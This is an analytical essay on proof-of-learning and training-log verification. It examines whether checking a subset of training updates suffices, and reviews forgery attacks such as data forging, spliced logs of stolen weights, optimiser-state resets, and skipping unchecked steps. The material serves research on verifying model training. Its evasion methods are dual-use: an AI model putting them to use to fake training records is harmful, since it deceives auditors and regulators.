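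The method would not save a verifier any computation either. Gunn's experiment used 500 random combinations, and each takes at least as much computation as a full replay. The formula in the proof gives about 80,000 combinations for a 1% chance of failure and ε = 0.1, where ε scales the prediction error.

### Other routes to the same weights

In the route sense, an update is necessary only if no valid run can reach the final weights without it. Two honest training runs rarely end at the same weights. Fang and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture, data and optimiser, varying only the random starting weights and the sampling of the data. For ResNet-20, the final weights of two runs were on average 71.5 apart, although they were only 55.5 from zero. For ResNet-50, they were 58.1 apart and 44.6 from zero. For both networks, the directions from zero to the two runs' final weights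 differ by about 80 degrees.

Fang and colleagues also used these distances to test the hypothesis that the true distance is zero, and rejected it with p-values below 10⁻⁷⁰. That hypothesis is easy to reject because any difference contradicts it. The comparison with the length of the weights is more informative, but it only shows that a new run will not reach the same weights by accident.

They then tried to steer a new run towards the old weights. For every training example, they checked whether one step on that example would bring a differently initialised model closer to those weights. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training. A batch gradient is an average of single-example gradients, so for small enough steps no batch would help either. Inventing new training data also failed, because lowering the training loss often conflicted with approaching the old weights. These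 experiments do not rule out a cleverer method.

It is easier to show that other routes exist if the starting weights can be anything. For any batch B, consider weights W′ from which one step on B leads to the final weights:

W′ − η∇L_B(W′) = W_T.

If the learning rate times the curvature stays between −1 and 1, with some margin, in every direction, this equation has exactly one solution by a standard fixed-point argument. Each of the 390 batches in an epoch then has its own last step that ends at the same final weights. Repeating the argument for each earlier step leads back to a set of starting weights, but these may not pass the verifier's test for randomness. The last update is therefore not necessary in the route sense if the starting weights are unrestricted. It is still an open problem whether the final weights determine the route when the starting weights are restricted.

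Even a fixed series of checkpoints may be compatible with different training data. Thudi and colleagues use the term "forging" for replacing the data in a training log. The forger keeps all the weights unchanged and looks for other batches that would have produced nearly the same updates. A developer might do this to claim that a model was never trained on a certain person's data. This is easier than forging a log for a stolen model, because the developer already has every genuine checkpoint.

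Forging is possible because the gradient of a batch is an average over its examples. If the update from a single example has total variance σ² around the mean update, the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a batch update is at least ε away from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is a trivial 100% for a batch of 100 examples but only 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two batch updates within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so one batch can replace the other.

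Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. To remove an example from the log, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to the logged update. The error was below 10⁻⁴ and fell to about 10⁻⁶ with large batches.

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same weights at a given step. The conditions are quick to check on a checkpoint, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including ones that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. This is compatible with the result of Thudi and colleagues, who accepted a small error instead of requiring an exact match. Baluta and colleagues also found that such small errors grow during training and lead to noticeably different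 final models.

How much protection this gives depends on how much honest replays differ. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the errors of honest replays and forged updates on four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. When they replaced every example in a batch, the forged update's error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, both in standard 32-bit training and in float16, a 16-bit number format. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format with more rounding noise, it was still about 100 times as large.

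Replacing only one example was sometimes much harder to detect. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, the forging error was about the same size as the honest error or ten times larger. The forgeries worked best when the model already did well on the original example, because that example then contributes little to the gradient, so another example with a small gradient can replace it.

A zero tolerance would expose all these approximate forgeries, but it would also reject some honest provers. When Suliman and colleagues replayed a deterministic training run of LeNet, they found no error on the same type of GPU and an error of about 10⁻⁶ on a different type. That is as large as the error of the best forgeries reported by Thudi and colleagues. Suliman and colleagues therefore consider a zero tolerance unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware.

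There may still be exact forgeries that the known methods don't produce. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues turned the search for one into a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most solutions are not usable data, because an image needs pixel values between 0 and 255 and a valid label. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a usable solution may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

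*The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that approximate forgeries, data points that reproduce a gradient to within ε, make up a share of all possible data points that is at most of the order of ε^((d−r)/2). Here d is the number of values in a data point, and r is a smaller number that depends on how the gradient varies with the data. If d − r is 20 and ε is 0.01, this share is at most about 10⁻²⁰. A random search would practically never find a forgery, although an adversary might construct one deliberately.

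If forging were impossible at every step, each update would require particular data, given the weights before and after it. The update might still be unnecessary for the final model, because another run could reach the same model through entirely different weights.

### Why necessity does not make a subset representative

A model with one weight is enough to disprove the claimed equivalence. Let the loss be 5W², so the gradient is 10W, and let the learning rate be 0.1. A correct step from any weight W leads to W − 0.1 × 10W = 0. The prover submits a log with two updates, 3 → 2 → 0. The first update is invalid, because a correct step from 3 leads to 0, but the second is valid.

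Removing the invalid update would not change the final model, because the remaining step would start from 3 and still end at 0. If the valid update were removed instead, the run would end at 2. The valid update is therefore necessary in the exact sense, in the tolerance sense for any δ below 2, and in the behavioural sense if the model's answers depend on W. The invalid update is unnecessary in all three senses, so a verifier who replays only the necessary update accepts an invalid log. In the route sense neither update is necessary, since the correct run 3 → 0 → 0 ends at 0 without either. The verifier then has nothing to replay and still accepts the log.

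The same thing can happen with real networks. When a forger fills the end of a log with copied checkpoints, as in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, leaving out the invented updates would not change the final model, yet these are the updates the verifier needs to check. If a copied ending is the only possible fault, the last update alone is a representative subset, even though it is unnecessary in every sense. The equivalence therefore fails in the other direction too.

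An update's necessity depends on what it did, while its validity depends on whether the declared data and settings produce it. If g is the logged update and g′ is the replayed one, leaving out the update introduces an error of −g, while the fault in the update is g − g′. A large honest update may be highly necessary even though its g − g′ is close to zero. For a copied checkpoint, g is zero, but g − g′ can be as large as a genuine update. The verifier therefore can't tell which updates are wrong from how much each contributed to the final model.

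### If only the final model matters

The claim can be partly repaired by assuming that an error matters only if it moves the final weights more than some limit away from the result of correct training. The verifier can then skip updates where errors would fade before the end. This requires an upper bound on the size of each error, and the combined effect of all skipped errors must stay below the limit.

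Suppose the curvature is 5 in every direction, the learning rate is 0.1, each error is at most 1, and the limit is 0.001. Each later step halves an error, so an error with 11 steps still to come shrinks to at most 0.5¹¹. All errors at least that far from the end add up to less than 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, which is below the limit. The verifier therefore needs to replay only the last 11 updates, whether the run has a hundred steps or 78,000. Under the new premise, it doesn't matter if all the earlier updates are invalid.

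If the curvature is 0, however, an error of 1 at any step is still 1 in the final weights, so the verifier has to replay all 78,000 updates. A real network has directions of both kinds, and most directions in the one that Belrose and Scherlis examined preserved errors. One fault along such a direction is enough to move the final weights beyond the limit. The verifier could instead limit changes in behaviour and ignore directions that do not affect ordinary inputs, but it would then miss changes that appear only on unusual ones.

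Finding out which errors fade also takes a lot of computing resources. Belrose and Scherlis used a method whose memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. For ResNet-20, the table of effects on the final weights would have about 73 billion entries and take up roughly 290 gigabytes. The verifier would also have to calculate the curvature from the logged weights, which a forger may have invented.

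The premise is most limiting when the verifier wants to know how the model was trained. A customer who only wants the correct final weights loses nothing if the provider skipped steps that made no difference. But in the example with curvature 5, the provider could skip nearly the whole run and still pass, so the verifier would learn almost nothing about how much computation the training used. The verifier also could not establish which data the developer used. Thudi and colleagues concluded from their forgeries that "unlearning" an example can be defined only by the procedure the developer carried out, because training with or without that example can produce the same weights. If a developer replaced prohibited data in the log with other data that lead to nearly the same final weights, a verifier who accepts the premise would have no grounds to reject the log.

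## Whether later updates depend on earlier ones being correct

Instead of looking for updates that the final model needed, a verifier could look for ones that "would not exist if previous updates were not computed correctly". This is the other half of the claim by Fang and colleagues. If such updates existed, replaying one near the end of a run would also check everything before it. The idea is plausible because each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. However, a later update can depend on earlier ones in different ways:

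- Causal dependence means that a wrong step changes what happens afterwards.
- Evidential dependence means that finding a later update valid makes it more likely that the earlier ones were valid.
- Cryptographic dependence means that a later entry in the log contains a fingerprint of the earlier entries, so nobody can alter them without altering it.

To skip updates safely, the verifier needs a later update's validity to be evidence that the earlier ones were valid. Each training update depends causally on the ones before it, and hashes can add a cryptographic dependence, but neither provides that evidence.

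### Valid steps from wrong weights

In most honest runs, later updates causally depend on earlier ones being correct. If step 100 had gone wrong, step 101 would have started from different weights and produced at least a slightly different update. But to use this dependence, a verifier would have to know the correct update at step 101, which requires replaying the first 100 steps. Replaying step 101 alone tests only whether the logged update follows from the logged weights just before it.

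Jia and colleagues rely on this when they check a log piece by piece. They describe training as a Markov process, one whose future depends on its past only through its present state:

Pr(Wₜ₊₁ | W₀, …, Wₜ) = Pr(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ),

where W stands for the weights together with the settings at that step. Software libraries such as PyTorch use the same property when they overwrite the old weights with the new ones, since no later step will need the old ones again.

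Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used it on a larger scale in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They wanted to repeat the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They loaded the released checkpoint from the start of that stage, including its optimiser state, and followed the official recipe for 23,852 steps. They did not have to repeat the earlier training on 4 trillion tokens or know whether its steps were correct.

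A step that the prover computes honestly from wrong weights is therefore a valid update. In the one-weight example 3 → 2 → 0, the second update of −2 is valid, but it occurs only because the first update was wrong. A correct first step would have reached 0, and the second update would then have been zero.

The same point can be put in terms of probability. When a later update passes, Bayes' rule tells the verifier to multiply the odds that an earlier one was valid by

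Pr(later update passes | earlier one valid) / Pr(later update passes | earlier one invalid).

If the prover computed the later step honestly from whatever weights the log contains, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the verifier learns nothing about the earlier update.

The ratio can exceed 1 if a single decision by the prover affects both updates, such as using 16-bit arithmetic throughout the run. Relying on this means assuming something about how provers cheat, and it doesn't help against a prover who computes most steps honestly.

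### The splice

Jia and colleagues constructed a forgery in which all but one of the updates are valid. The forger has stolen the final weights W_T and trains them for one more epoch, producing a log of valid updates from W_T to a slightly different model that performs about as well. On its own, this log would fail verification because it starts from trained weights. The forger therefore trains a second network from random weights for s steps and puts that log first. The combined log starts from properly random weights and ends at a good model. Its only invalid update is the jump from the second network's weights to W_T. With s = 390, the forger computes 780 training steps, or 1% of the owner's 78,000.

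The updates after the jump all depend on it, but each one is valid, so replaying any number of them reveals nothing about the jump.

For both of the networks that Jia and colleagues tested, the jump was about as large as the distance between two independently trained models, and far larger than any honest update. A verifier who replays the largest update in each epoch would therefore find it. This rule selects the invalid update itself and doesn't infer anything about one update from another. If the verifier instead replays the same number of updates chosen at random, which is 200 for a log of 200 epochs and 78,000 updates, the probability of finding the jump is only 1/390, or about 0.26%. A verifier who initially gives a 10% chance that the log contains a splice would still give a 9.98% chance after all 200 random replays passed. Finding the jump with 99% probability would take 77,220 random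 replays.

The same trick can hide training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a developer who "glues" the beginning of one run to the end of another. The final model comes from the second run, but the log omits the beginning of that run, so the developer could have used any data there without declaring it.

### What hashes can fix

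A hash chain makes each entry in a log depend on all the earlier ones. If H is a hash function, the prover computes

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, Wₜ, batch t)

at every step and publishes the last value. Changing one early checkpoint would change every later hash, including the published one. But a forger who assembles a splice before computing the hashes gets a perfectly consistent chain. The chain fixes the content and order of the entries without showing that any of them is correct.

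Choi and colleagues use hashes to constrain the training run itself. They require the prover to derive the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r),

where d₁ to d_a are the training examples, ∘ joins strings together, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose. The seed then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the prover alters a single bit of one example, the whole order changes. This blocks forgeries that need specially made examples, because the forger has to fix the data before knowing which weights each example will meet.

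Requiring a properly derived order does not block the splice. When Choi and colleagues tested a splice, they assumed that the forger had followed such an order on both sides of the join. Each stretch was consistent with the rules, but the jump between them remained.

### Optimiser state as a record of earlier steps

Optimiser state does keep a record of earlier gradients. With momentum, a step computes

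vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + ∇ₜ and Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηvₜ₊₁,

where ∇ₜ is the gradient on the current batch and μ is often 0.9. A gradient's contribution to v then halves about every 7 steps. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps a running average of squared gradients, with a decay factor β₂ that is usually 0.999. A contribution to that average takes about 693 steps to halve, which is nearly two epochs at 390 steps each. An update computed with Adam therefore depends directly on gradients from thousands of steps earlier, and the weights alone no longer form a Markov process.

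Later updates still depend on earlier ones only through the weights and the averages together. Once the log includes the averages, the verifier takes them as given, along with the weights, when it replays an update. In OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues, the evidence for each interval includes the optimiser state at the start of the interval whenever the replay needs it. The forger can then set the averages to zero at the jump to the stolen weights and train from there, and every later update will pass.

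A verifier can detect this Adam reset without replaying any updates. Squares are never negative, so Adam's average of squared gradients can't shrink by more than 0.1% in one step, but the reset drops it to zero. The forger can avoid detection by carrying the averages from the first stretch across the jump.

Logging the optimiser state also creates a new place to hide a fault. Suppose the loss is flat, so that all gradients are zero, with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. If the log gives the momentum as 100 when it should be 0, the next steps move the weight by 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, and by 90 in total. Replays that start from the logged momentum reproduce all these steps exactly. The update before them also passes if the verifier compares only the resulting weights, because the false momentum has not yet moved them. The verifier would then accept the log even after replaying every update from its logged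 state. To find the fault, it also has to compare the optimiser state at the end of each update. Su and colleagues treat attacks that directly target the optimiser state as out of scope.

A prover might leave the optimizer state out of the log to make it smaller, since Adam's two averages take up twice as much space as the weights. If the weights are available at every step, the verifier can rebuild the averages by recomputing earlier gradients. A splice then affects more than one replay, because the averages rebuilt after the jump include gradients from before it. A forger who plans ahead can train the second stretch with those same averages, and its updates will still pass. A developer who has to end the log with an existing model can't do this, because that model's weights came from a run with different averages. If the mismatch exceeds the tolerance, one jump invalidates a series of later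 updates.

Here later updates do depend on earlier ones in a way the verifier can test, but the test saves no computation. Suppose β₂ = 0.999 and the verifier replays one update in every 693 to try to catch the series. A gradient's contribution takes 4,603 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size, so rebuilding the averages accurately for each replay takes thousands of earlier gradients. These stretches overlap, so the verifier ends up computing every gradient in the run.

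### Starting weights and earlier models

Checking the starting weights gives the verifier one state that doesn't depend on any earlier update. Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for this, and ResNet-50's weights failed it after a single training step. When they trained a network for 50 steps and then ran training backwards for 50, the resulting weights also failed.

Choi and colleagues consider such statistical tests too loose, because a forger can still choose convenient starting weights. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, ignores the order of the values. A forger could draw random weights honestly and then rearrange them within each layer, putting the largest where the stolen model's weights are largest, without changing the test result. Deriving the starting weights from a hash of the data prevents this, because the verifier can recompute them exactly.

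A splice passes either test because its first stretch does start from random weights. The verified start is evidence for the later weights only if every update in between is also valid, and the verifier would have to replay all of those updates to know that.

If training started from an existing model, the verifier also needs the log for that model and for each earlier model it was built on. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. A valid log of the later training is no evidence about the earlier training, so without this rule a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and describe the stolen weights as a lucky initialisation. A verifier who keeps a record of accepted logs can look up the earlier ones instead of checking them again. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of the chances for its logs. If each log passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes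 about 90% of the time.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, applies a similar idea within a single run. The prover records snapshots of the weights and must later supply a training log that leads to each one. A snapshot is a nearly deterministic result of the settings and the sequence of data, so according to the proposal, the prover would have to reveal the true settings and data, provided that the verifier could reliably detect fakes. That condition is essential because determinism doesn't rule out other logs that appear to lead to the same weights.

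### Traces of earlier training in later weights

The Markov argument is only about whether the next step is valid. The current weights may still contain information about how training reached them, and this possibility is the strongest argument for evidential dependence.

Choi and colleagues looked for such information in a language model's loss on its own training data. For an example d and weights W, they define

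M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

so M is large when the model does unusually well on d. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved 18 checkpoints. M was highest for each segment of data at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on it, and then declined gradually. They also made a spliced log that switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint. There, M for the earlier segments dropped abruptly at the join. The weights after the jump showed no sign of the data that the log listed before it.

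Computing M requires only the model's loss on a set of examples, with no training steps. Choi and colleagues estimate that all their new tests together take 1.3% of the computation of the original training when they sample 1% of the data, although they used all the data to illustrate the splice.

Some of this information survives in the final weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compare a model with a palimpsest, a parchment on which new writing covers traces of the old. They measure the probability that the finished model assigns to each example in a sample of the training data, then calculate the rank correlation between these probabilities and the order in which the examples appeared in training. If the developer shuffled the data and the model did not come from that run, the expected correlation is zero.

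For models that did come from the run, the correlation was usually between 0.001 and 0.1, which is small but clearly detectable with enough examples. The standard error of a correlation is about 1/√n, so with 250,000 examples a correlation of 0.01 is five standard errors from zero. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the order of the first epoch was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens (p < 10⁻¹⁰). In a later version of the model, it was still detectable after 2,300 billion more tokens (p < 10⁻⁴).

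The test also revealed a probable mistake in a model's documentation. EleutherAI, the developer of pythia-2.8b-deduped, said the model had trained on a dataset without duplicates. The model's probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that dataset (p = 0.91) but a clear one with the order of the version that includes duplicates (p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰). Kuditipudi and colleagues concluded, without replaying any training steps, that the label was probably wrong.

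Anyone who has the finished model could defeat the test by measuring the probabilities first and then declaring an order that places the most probable examples last. The correlation is evidence only if the developer fixed the order before training, which the seed of Choi and colleagues is meant to ensure. Even then, the developer can choose among 2³² values of r, about 4.3 billion. By trying them all, a forger could expect to find an order that fits the finished model with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by luck, and changing one character of the data would allow as many attempts again. Such a search could produce a p-value of 10⁻⁴, but nothing close to the Pythia result.

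How much of the order remains visible also depends on the learning rate. In their rerun of OLMo 2 1B, Banaei and colleagues replaced a small part of the data with documents the model had not seen before, and compared the result with the official run. Training on documents inserted before step 4,000 raised their log-probability by 0.0843 per token at the first checkpoint afterwards, but only 21% of this gain remained at the end. For documents inserted after step 20,000, the initial gain was only 0.0217, because the learning rate was falling towards zero, but 82% of it remained. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018, so the final weights contained very little information about which documents came first. The intermediate checkpoints showed clearly when each group had arrived, but a verifier with only the finished model, rather than a full log, can't use them.

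The traces are easier to detect in a collection than in a single document. Banaei and colleagues' basic test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with the official run as an ideal comparison. With 13 pairs of documents, each an inserted document and a similar one left out, they could detect training on the collection 80% of the time. After post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. However, training on similar documents can produce a similar effect. Scientific papers that neither run had trained on gained 0.0421 per token from the insertion of other papers, more than the extra 0.0232 that a paper gained from being inserted itself.

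A developer can also overwrite the traces. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small language model on six sets of invented names, one after another. A simple classifier reading the model's activations could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, where chance is 50%. When they trained the model on one of the earlier sets again, its names moved to the "most recent" position. A developer who briefly repeats old data at the end of a run could therefore make that data look recently learned.

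These traces, where present, are evidence that the model trained on roughly the declared data in roughly the declared order. A verifier can use them to detect a splice between runs with different data or a different order, and so rule out one kind of fault pattern before replaying any updates. The verifier can't use them to confirm that individual updates were correct, because if a saboteur tampers with one step and training then continues on the declared data, the later weights will show almost the same traces as those of an honest run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect small additions of data or backdoors inserted through small changes to the weights.

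## Which properties might make some updates more important

A verifier that cannot select updates by whether they are necessary, or by what depends on them, might still select them by a property it can measure. Fang and colleagues left open which property to use. Research on training suggests four candidates: an update's size, its direction, its position in the run, and the curvature of the loss around it. A useful property must have some connection with the final model or with likely faults. Measuring it should also take less computation than replaying the update, and the prover should not be able to adjust it at will.

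### Size

The top-Q rule of Jia and colleagues selects updates by size. The verifier subtracts each logged checkpoint from the next, measures the length of the difference, sorts the updates within each epoch and replays the Q largest. For E epochs with k steps between checkpoints, this takes E·Q·k training steps. In the ResNet-20 run, Q = 5 and k = 1 give 200 × 5 × 1 = 1,000 steps, or 1.3% of the original 78,000. With k = 12, it takes 12,000 steps, or 15%. If the prover saves only one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch contains a single update, and even Q = 1 means replaying the whole run. The rule therefore saves computation only when the log is large. Sorting the updates takes very little computation, but the verifier has to read every checkpoint to do it.

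Jia and colleagues gave two reasons for checking the largest updates. First, honest updates tend to be small, because a large step can overshoot the minimum. Second, a forger who wants to use less computation than the owner has to cover the same distance in fewer genuine steps, which should leave some conspicuously large updates in the log. The splice fits this description, and Q = 1 was enough to find its jump. Both reasons are about what a forgery looks like, and neither implies that large updates matter more to the finished model. They also assume that the forger has not adapted to the rule.

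Fang and colleagues object that the rule scores each update in isolation, while choosing a representative subset requires considering how updates relate to one another. Their forged logs passed verification under the rule with Q = 5, even though the unchecked updates were invalid.

The objection is right about the top-Q rule but slightly too general. If faults persist to the end of a run once they start, the last update is representative, and a verifier can choose it without measuring anything. This kind of choice requires the faults in different updates to be related. A verifier may know how they are related from the way a certain kind of mistake arises, but can't learn this from the size of an update.

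Jia and colleagues had already considered a prover who knows Q, and they suggested three remedies, which were a larger Q, some additional random checks, and periodic checks of the model's performance. Raising Q to 50 would take 10,000 replayed steps, and a prover who learned the new value would be in the same position as before. A larger Q also makes honest provers more likely to fail, because their logs must pass more comparisons. If each honest update passes 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a log passes all 1,000 comparisons 37% of the time.

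Adding random checks to a selection based on size can catch faults that the selection misses. If every update outside the selection is invalid, replaying any one of them exposes the forgery. Random checks find small faults if they are common, and sorting by size finds large faults even when they are rare. A fault that is both rare and small, such as one sabotaged step of ordinary size, can escape both methods.

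Checking performance after every epoch can take more computation than replaying the largest updates. A training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, in which the network computes its answers without learning from them. Testing ResNet-20 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images therefore takes as much computation as about 26 training steps on batches of 128. Over 200 epochs, that adds up to 5,200 steps, about five times as many as replaying the five largest updates in each epoch. Testing on a sample of 1,000 images would reduce this to 520 steps, but the measurement would be less precise.

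The prover also has a good deal of control over the size of updates. In the blog post *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues point out that the verifier replays training with settings the prover supplied and has no way to confirm that they are the right ones. One of those settings is the learning rate, which multiplies every update. A verifier who treats size as evidence therefore relies partly on what the prover declares.

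### Direction

Two updates of the same length can lead to very different places. Fang and colleagues reason that noise which turns an update is more dangerous to training than noise which stretches it, and that an update pointing the opposite way would raise the loss. Since honest training succeeds despite its noise, the noise must leave the direction mostly intact. Their Lemma 3 provides a way to test this. For any angle θ there is a number α such that the logged update g and the replayed update g′ are at most θ apart if

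‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

For α up to 1, elementary geometry gives the largest allowed angle as θ = 2 arcsin(α/2). This is 60 degrees for α = 1, which is the rule of thumb described earlier, about 29 degrees for α = 0.5, and about 6 degrees for α = 0.1. The same inequality limits the longer update to at most 1 + α times the length of the shorter one.

A tolerance that shrinks with the update might reject honest runs with very small steps. Fang and colleagues tested for this by training with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, and all five runs passed. The verifier knows g′ only after replaying an update, so it can use the lemma to judge that update but not to choose which updates to replay.

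A verifier can compute the angle between one update and the next from the log alone, with a single multiplication per weight. This measure relates updates to one another, as Fang and colleagues require, but its normal value depends on the optimiser. If gradients were independent random vectors, two successive updates of plain gradient descent on ResNet-20 would be almost exactly perpendicular. With momentum of 0.9, they would share most of their content and be only about 26 degrees apart. By this measure, a jump between two unrelated models would stand out only in the run with momentum.

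Real gradients are not independent, and in language models the angle between successive updates can depend on momentum. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines models with 22 million to a billion weights, trained with Muon, a recent optimiser. Without momentum, successive updates tended to point partly against each other, as they also did with stochastic gradient descent. With momentum of 0.95, the updates of a 130-million-weight model were positively aligned. A verifier would need to know which angles are normal for the declared optimiser before treating any as suspicious, and would still miss a fault that preserves the usual angle.

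### Position in the run

Some evidence suggests that the first part of training matters most. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) describes experiments that gave a network degraded input, such as blurred images, for part of its training. If this happened early, the network never fully recovered, even after long training on normal input. The effect resembles the lasting damage to an animal's sight when its vision is obstructed in infancy. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduced much of this behaviour in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, where it depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

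A verifier could replay just an early period of training if only that period mattered, but nobody has established where it ends. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier research found critical periods early in training but did not determine the exact epoch. Estimates collected in *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) range from 10–20 epochs to 25–100 epochs for small image datasets, and from 30% to 50% of the run for language models. For the ResNet-20 run, replaying 10 epochs takes 3,900 steps and 100 epochs takes 39,000. The estimates differ partly because they refer to different properties, such as sensitivity to regularisation or to degraded input.

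Language models need a different approach because they often see each piece of training text only once. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) defined an example's influence as the change in the final model's loss on other text when the example is removed from one particular step and the rest of the run is left as it was. They estimated this with the same product of matrices that describes how an error reaches the final weights. In Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, influence was very high for a short time at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

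Wang and colleagues tested the finding by selecting training data in only some parts of the run. Selecting data in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of selecting it throughout. Selecting it in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000, together less than half of the run, gave nearly all of the benefit. They say the earliest examples matter because gradients are large at the start and shrink quickly afterwards. Examples in the long middle of the run lose influence because later examples teach the model similar things.

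A verifier could not easily obtain these scores from an ordinary training log. The method needs information about the gradient of every example at every step, which Wang and colleagues recorded during training and compressed to 171 gigabytes. A verifier would have to trust the prover's record or recompute the gradients, which amounts to a full replay. The method also treats training as plain gradient descent, although most language models use Adam or a variant of it.

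A much simpler measure requires only the training settings. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

Wₜ = (1 − ηₜγ)Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ,

where uₜ is Adam's rescaled average gradient and γ is the strength of the decay. Each step shrinks whatever earlier updates contributed, so the share of update i in the final weights is proportional to

cᵢ = ηᵢγ(1 − ηᵢ₊₁γ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂γ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tγ).

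With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update's direct contribution to the weights shrinks by 0.003% at each step and halves in about 23,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, 5% of the first update's direct contribution is left.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested how well these shares predict what a model retains. They ran the finished model on its training batches in their original order and plotted the loss. A dip in the curve shows where in the run the model retained more than usual. They collected 600 such curves from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. The shares alone overstated how much the models retained from early batches, because later training changes which weights suit a given batch. After a correction for position in the run, the predicted and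 measured curve shapes had a correlation of about 0.98. Large changes to Adam's own averaging, including switching momentum off, hardly affected the curves.

Their analysis also explains a puzzling result with Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta. Its developers ended training with a selection of mathematics problems, which greatly improved the mathematics scores of the 8-billion-weight model but not those of the largest model, which has 405 billion weights. For the larger model, this phase covered only 40 million tokens at 16 million per step, or about three steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero, so the shares of those updates were practically zero.

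This can be reconciled with the rising influence that Wang and colleagues found towards the end of training, because they divided each score by the learning rate. Their curve shows an update's effect per unit of learning rate. If the learning rate falls to zero, the last updates have almost no effect, however sensitive the model is to them. At the start of training, the two studies differ because they measured different things. An early batch can change the course of later training and improve the model's loss on other text, even if the model retains almost nothing of the batch itself.

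An update's position in the run and its learning rate can be read from a log with almost no computation, but the prover can see them too. A verifier who replays only the influential parts of a run leaves the long middle stretch unchecked. A prover who wants to save computation would do best to skip steps there, since this would harm the model least and so attract the fewest complaints. A regulator who used this method to check how much computation went into the model would then miss most of the skipped steps.

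### Curvature

The loss usually curves steeply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most others. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that, after a short initial period, the gradient lies mostly within the most steeply curved directions, about one for each class in the data. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, that would be ten directions among 270,000. These directions also changed slowly, which suggested that learning might happen almost entirely within them. If so, a verifier could have summarised each update in ten numbers, one per direction, and concentrated on the updates that moved the weights furthest along those directions.

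In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this by keeping only the part of each update that lay in the steep directions, and the training loss stopped falling. They found similar behaviour with momentum and adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and called the alignment between the gradient and the steep directions spurious.

An update can lie mostly along a direction in which nothing is learned. Let the loss be 10x² + 0.05y², with a learning rate of 0.1, starting from x = 1 and y = 10. The curvature is 20 along x and 0.1 along y. The gradient is (20, 1), so the first step changes x by −2 and y by −0.1. More than 99% of the squared length of this update lies along x, but x only moves from 1 to −1, where the loss from x is still 10, and the next step moves it back to 1. All the progress comes from the small part of the update along y, which shrinks y by 1%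 at every step and reduces the loss from y from 5 to 0.67 after 100 steps.

Experiments on neural networks have found the same pattern. In *BSFA* (2025), changing the size of the steep part of each update affected the stability of training but barely affected its speed, while changing the size of the remaining part affected speed markedly. In *DOME* (2025), removing the part of the gradient in the directions where the gradients of individual examples differ most did not slow training, and the loss at a given step was slightly lower, which suggests that this part is mostly noise.

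Removing the steep part of updates can still make training unstable. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that networks trained without it from the start often matched ordinary training in accuracy, but frequently diverged at higher learning rates. Whether a given part of an update lowers the loss also depends on the step size, and *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives exact conditions for this. The main consequence for verification is that an update can be large mostly because of noise or back-and-forth movement, so the top-Q rule may rank updates largely by the part that contributes least to learning.

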